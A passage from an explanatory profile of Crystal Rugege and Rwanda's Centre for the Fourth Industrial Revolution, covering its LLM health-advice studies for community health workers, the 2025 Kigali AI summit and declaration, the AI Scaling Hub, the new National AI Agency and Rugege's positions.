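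Africa's young workforce gives it a large stake in how AI develops, which is a good reason to include African governments in the discussion, but it gives those governments little power over the companies that build the models. Minerals might give them more power, because buyers need the supply, but probably only if the mining countries bargain together. Rugege did not explain how she would turn either advantage into influence.

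She advised policymakers to start with access, meaning electricity and an internet connection, and then to make data and devices affordable. After that, she said, people need applications that work in their own languages and are useful enough to justify the effort. She said that about 97% of Rwandans had access to broadband but that adoption and usability still needed a lot of work. If that figure is right, coverage is no longer Rwanda's main obstacle, and the other needs she listed matter more.

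### AI for community health workers

The centre's largest health project tests that last point about language and usefulness. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who treat common complaints and decide whether to send a patient to a health centre. They have limited clinical training and follow a national decision tree, on paper or on a phone, that can miss unusual symptoms.

Around autumn 2023, the centre began work with Digital Umuganda, a Kigali AI company, on a model that translates between Kinyarwanda and English. The Gates Foundation supported the project. A health worker would describe a patient aloud in Kinyarwanda and hear advice in the same language from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Rugege hoped this would catch high-risk cases earlier and reduce unnecessary referrals.

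*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the next step, a comparison of the models with Rwandan clinicians. In four districts, 101 health workers recorded 7,143 questions about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 of these as incomplete, inaudible or otherwise unsuitable. Fourteen general practitioners (GPs) and six senior nurses answered 5,422 of the rest, and so did five LLMs. Senior doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 criteria, including possible harm and fit with local conditions, using a scale from 1 to 5.

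All five models scored significantly higher than the clinicians. On questions in English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53, while Meditron-70B, an open-source model, came last with 3.99. Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the GPs. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable, but the other four models averaged only 0.15 points lower than in English. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a GP's and $3.80 for a nurse's.

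The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity, reported that AI tools had outperformed clinicians in Rwanda. That is true of these answers, but the clinicians weren't examining patients. They trailed the models most for leaving out important information, and scored fairly well for avoiding irrelevant content. They earned a fixed fee per answer, so they had little reason to write at length, and the raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured replies. The questions were also unusually good, because the researchers had trained the health workers to include every relevant detail. But all five models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher.

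The study also suggests that a custom translation model may no longer be necessary. Digital Umuganda's tool, probably a version of the one Rugege described, translated the first 2,784 questions, and linguists left only 586 of them (21%) unedited. The researchers then switched to GPT-4o, and the linguists left 2,711 of the remaining 2,825 (96%) unedited. Since the best models also gave good answers when questioned directly in Kinyarwanda, the more lasting local contributions are probably the company's speech recognition and the collection of questions.

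Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if every health worker asked one question per working day, having people check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its raters. At that reduced rate, each check would still cost at least 200 times as much as the answer. A July 2026 follow-up, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses the same questions to examine whether a model can rate the answers instead.

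### The silent trial

The second phase is a "silent" trial, in which a model analyses real consultations but nobody involved in the patient's care sees its output. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan. A hundred health workers in two districts would record 800 consultations, half guided by paper forms and half by a phone app. Software would transcribe and translate each recording, and GPT-4 would then produce a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Panels of three GPs would judge whether the health worker's and the model's referral decisions were right.

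This is a much better test than the centre's earlier Babylon pilot, which relied on the company's answers to questions about its own product. But the model receives only the information the health worker thought to ask for, so the trial can't show whether it would have suggested better questions. The trial also excludes medical emergencies, although one of Rugege's hopes was to find high-risk patients sooner. It can still include patients whose condition is dangerous but not yet obviously so, and a second opinion would help them most.

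The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points, assuming that health workers would get 73.3% of referrals right. That figure is effectively a guess, because they took it from the GPs in the earlier comparison, which didn't measure referral decisions.

Recruitment began in July 2025. PATH, the global health non-profit leading the trial, promised results that September in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), and Menon and colleagues expected them by December. PATH had hoped to move on to a larger trial by the end of 2025. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. There is good evidence that LLMs can answer Rwandan health workers' questions well, but without the silent trial's results, this project has no evidence that they improve care.

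The centre's role is mostly organisational. It stores the trial's recordings on its server in Kigali and handles researchers' requests for the question data, which belongs to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the state health agency. Rugege is not an author of either paper, although the centre's staff contributed.

### The Global AI Summit on Africa

The centre pursued its third aim most visibly at the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. The centre and the ICT ministry hosted the summit in collaboration with the World Economic Forum, according to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025). Rugege, who led the centre, presented the summit's main document, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*.

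Six months earlier, she had said that the summit would focus on jobs and skills, and that about 100 African AI companies would show their products and pitch to investors. Prensa Latina's *First World Summit of AI concludes in Rwanda* (2025) counted more than 1,000 participants from 95 countries and over 100 AI companies, without specifying how many were African. CIPESA, an African digital policy group, put attendance at 2,000 from 97 countries. Turnout clearly met her goal, but the reports of the event don't include how much investment the companies found, which is more important.

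The centre helped produce the declaration with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, and Qhala, a technology company. *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Omilana, 2025) counts 54 signatories. The declaration's preamble refers to the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, which places the Kigali meeting in the same series (AI Expo Africa, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its commitments include ones on talent, open data, computing infrastructure and national AI policies, according to the Centre for International Law in Singapore (CIL, 2025). The signatories also proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and an Africa AI Council to coordinate strategy.

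The Kigali declaration named a target sum for a fund that did not yet exist, whereas the Connect Africa Summit of 2007 had ended with announced financing. The council was also at an early stage. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) describes its endorsement as "in principle", and Tech Labari's *Africa Launches Landmark AI Declaration at Global Summit in Kigali* reports that a roadmap was to follow at another summit in 2025. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* points out that there was little transparency about how governments would carry out earlier AI declarations or what became of the promised money. Geopolitical tensions also seem to have affected the Kigali event.

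The Gates Foundation said it would invest in AI "scaling labs" in four African countries, and the technology company Cassava announced an AI data centre. Rugege intended the summit to be the first in a series held every year or two.

Africa has since gained a larger formal role in at least one international body. In July 2026 President Kagame became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union set up with 44 founding members, according to allAfrica's *Kagame Named Co-Chair of New Global Commission on AI* (2026). The other co-chair is Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, counts eight African members, or 18%, close to Africa's share of the world's population. Rugege had asked for this kind of representation, but there is no public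 evidence that she or the summit helped bring it about.

### The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub

Many AI projects end as successful pilots that no ministry then funds or uses. The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which started in 2025, is meant to bring such tools into wide public use. Its projects include forecasting medical supply needs, helping with diagnosis in maternal health, and assessing learning in schools. The hub is probably one of the four labs the Gates Foundation announced in Kigali.

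allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026) places the hub under the ICT ministry and puts its funding at about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million), from partners including the Gates Foundation. But a job advertisement, C4IR Rwanda's *Lead, Data Governance & AI Safety*, introduces the centre as well as the hub and has the successful candidate report to the hub's director. Most likely the centre houses the hub or employs its staff, and the ministry is responsible for both. The lab in the 2024 strategy was for building and piloting tools, so the hub looks like the next stage of the same plan, with more money.

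The advertised job includes assessing the risks of every AI system the hub uses, auditing the systems throughout their use, and checking that datasets are representative. These duties are sensible and more specific than most of the National AI Policy. However, the person in the post works for the director whose projects they audit, so this internal checking is no substitute for outside review.

### The National AI Agency

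On 8 June 2026 Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National AI Agency, the country's first public institution devoted entirely to AI. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, told The New Times that several institutions were doing important work but none had a mandate to drive AI "at national scale". The agency is supposed to speed up projects, improve access to data and computing power, and attract talent and investment.

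Its mandate also includes AI ethics and safety. This makes some sense because the people who introduce a system learn a lot about how it fails. But staff whose success depends on rapid adoption have a reason to play down problems. RURA, the utilities regulator that wrote Rwanda's AI ethics guidelines, could act as a check if it keeps that role and has enough technical staff.

Ingabire said the agency would build on the centre rather than replace it. She described the centre as a platform for policy innovation, coordination, regulatory experiments and the governance of new technologies, and said the agency would have a "broader and more operational mandate". That division leaves the centre with roughly the work it did from 2020 to 2023. The agency's mandate covers skills, international engagement and putting AI tools into use, so it overlaps with all three aims of the centre's 2024 strategy.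 The centre will probably survive, but with a narrower role than Rugege had planned for it.

On 27 October Kagame appointed three senior officers, whom allAfrica's *National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026) names:

- Olivier Twagirayezu, chief operations officer, who had been director of the Scaling Hub since 2025 and previously spent five years at Smart Africa.
- Jessica Ingabire, chief delivery officer, who has a master's in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was an analyst in the president's office from 2018 to 2020.
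- Robert Kayinamura, chief strategy and partnerships officer.

Rugege was not among them. The announcement did not name a chief executive, and there was no public sign of one by early December 2026. Twagirayezu's move suggests the hub's work may move to the agency with him, which would take the centre further from running projects, but the government has not announced a transfer.

### Rugege's posts

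Rugege was still managing director of the centre in July 2026, according to her profile on the Forum's website. Her other positions are harder to date because the Africa Soft Power Project lists most of them on an undated page. The page must be from 2020 or later, since it describes her as head of the centre.

| Position | Status | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Managing director, C4IR Rwanda | Current | July 2026, World Economic Forum |
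| Independent non-executive director, I&M Bank Rwanda | Probably current; joined November 2017 | August 2025 or later, I&M Bank |
| Board member, Allan & Gill Gray Philanthropy | Unclear | Undated, Africa Soft Power Project |
| Advisory board, Andela (a technology recruitment company) | Unclear | Undated, Africa Soft Power Project |
| Advisory board, UN Development Programme's Africa Leading the 4th Industrial Revolution | Unclear | Undated, Africa Soft Power Project |
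| Digital Strategy Group, Africa-Europe Foundation | Unclear | Undated, Africa Soft Power Project |
| Director of strategy and operations, CMU-Africa | Past | Left in 2020 |
| Software engineer, IBM | Past | Left by 2008 |

Rugege's bank directorship is the role most likely to have changed. She reached nine years on the board in November 2026, and directors stop counting as independent at about that point under many corporate governance codes.

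Signé also introduced Rugege in 2024 as one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", but did not say which year's list she was on. Unlike her earlier awards, this honour relates directly to her work on AI.
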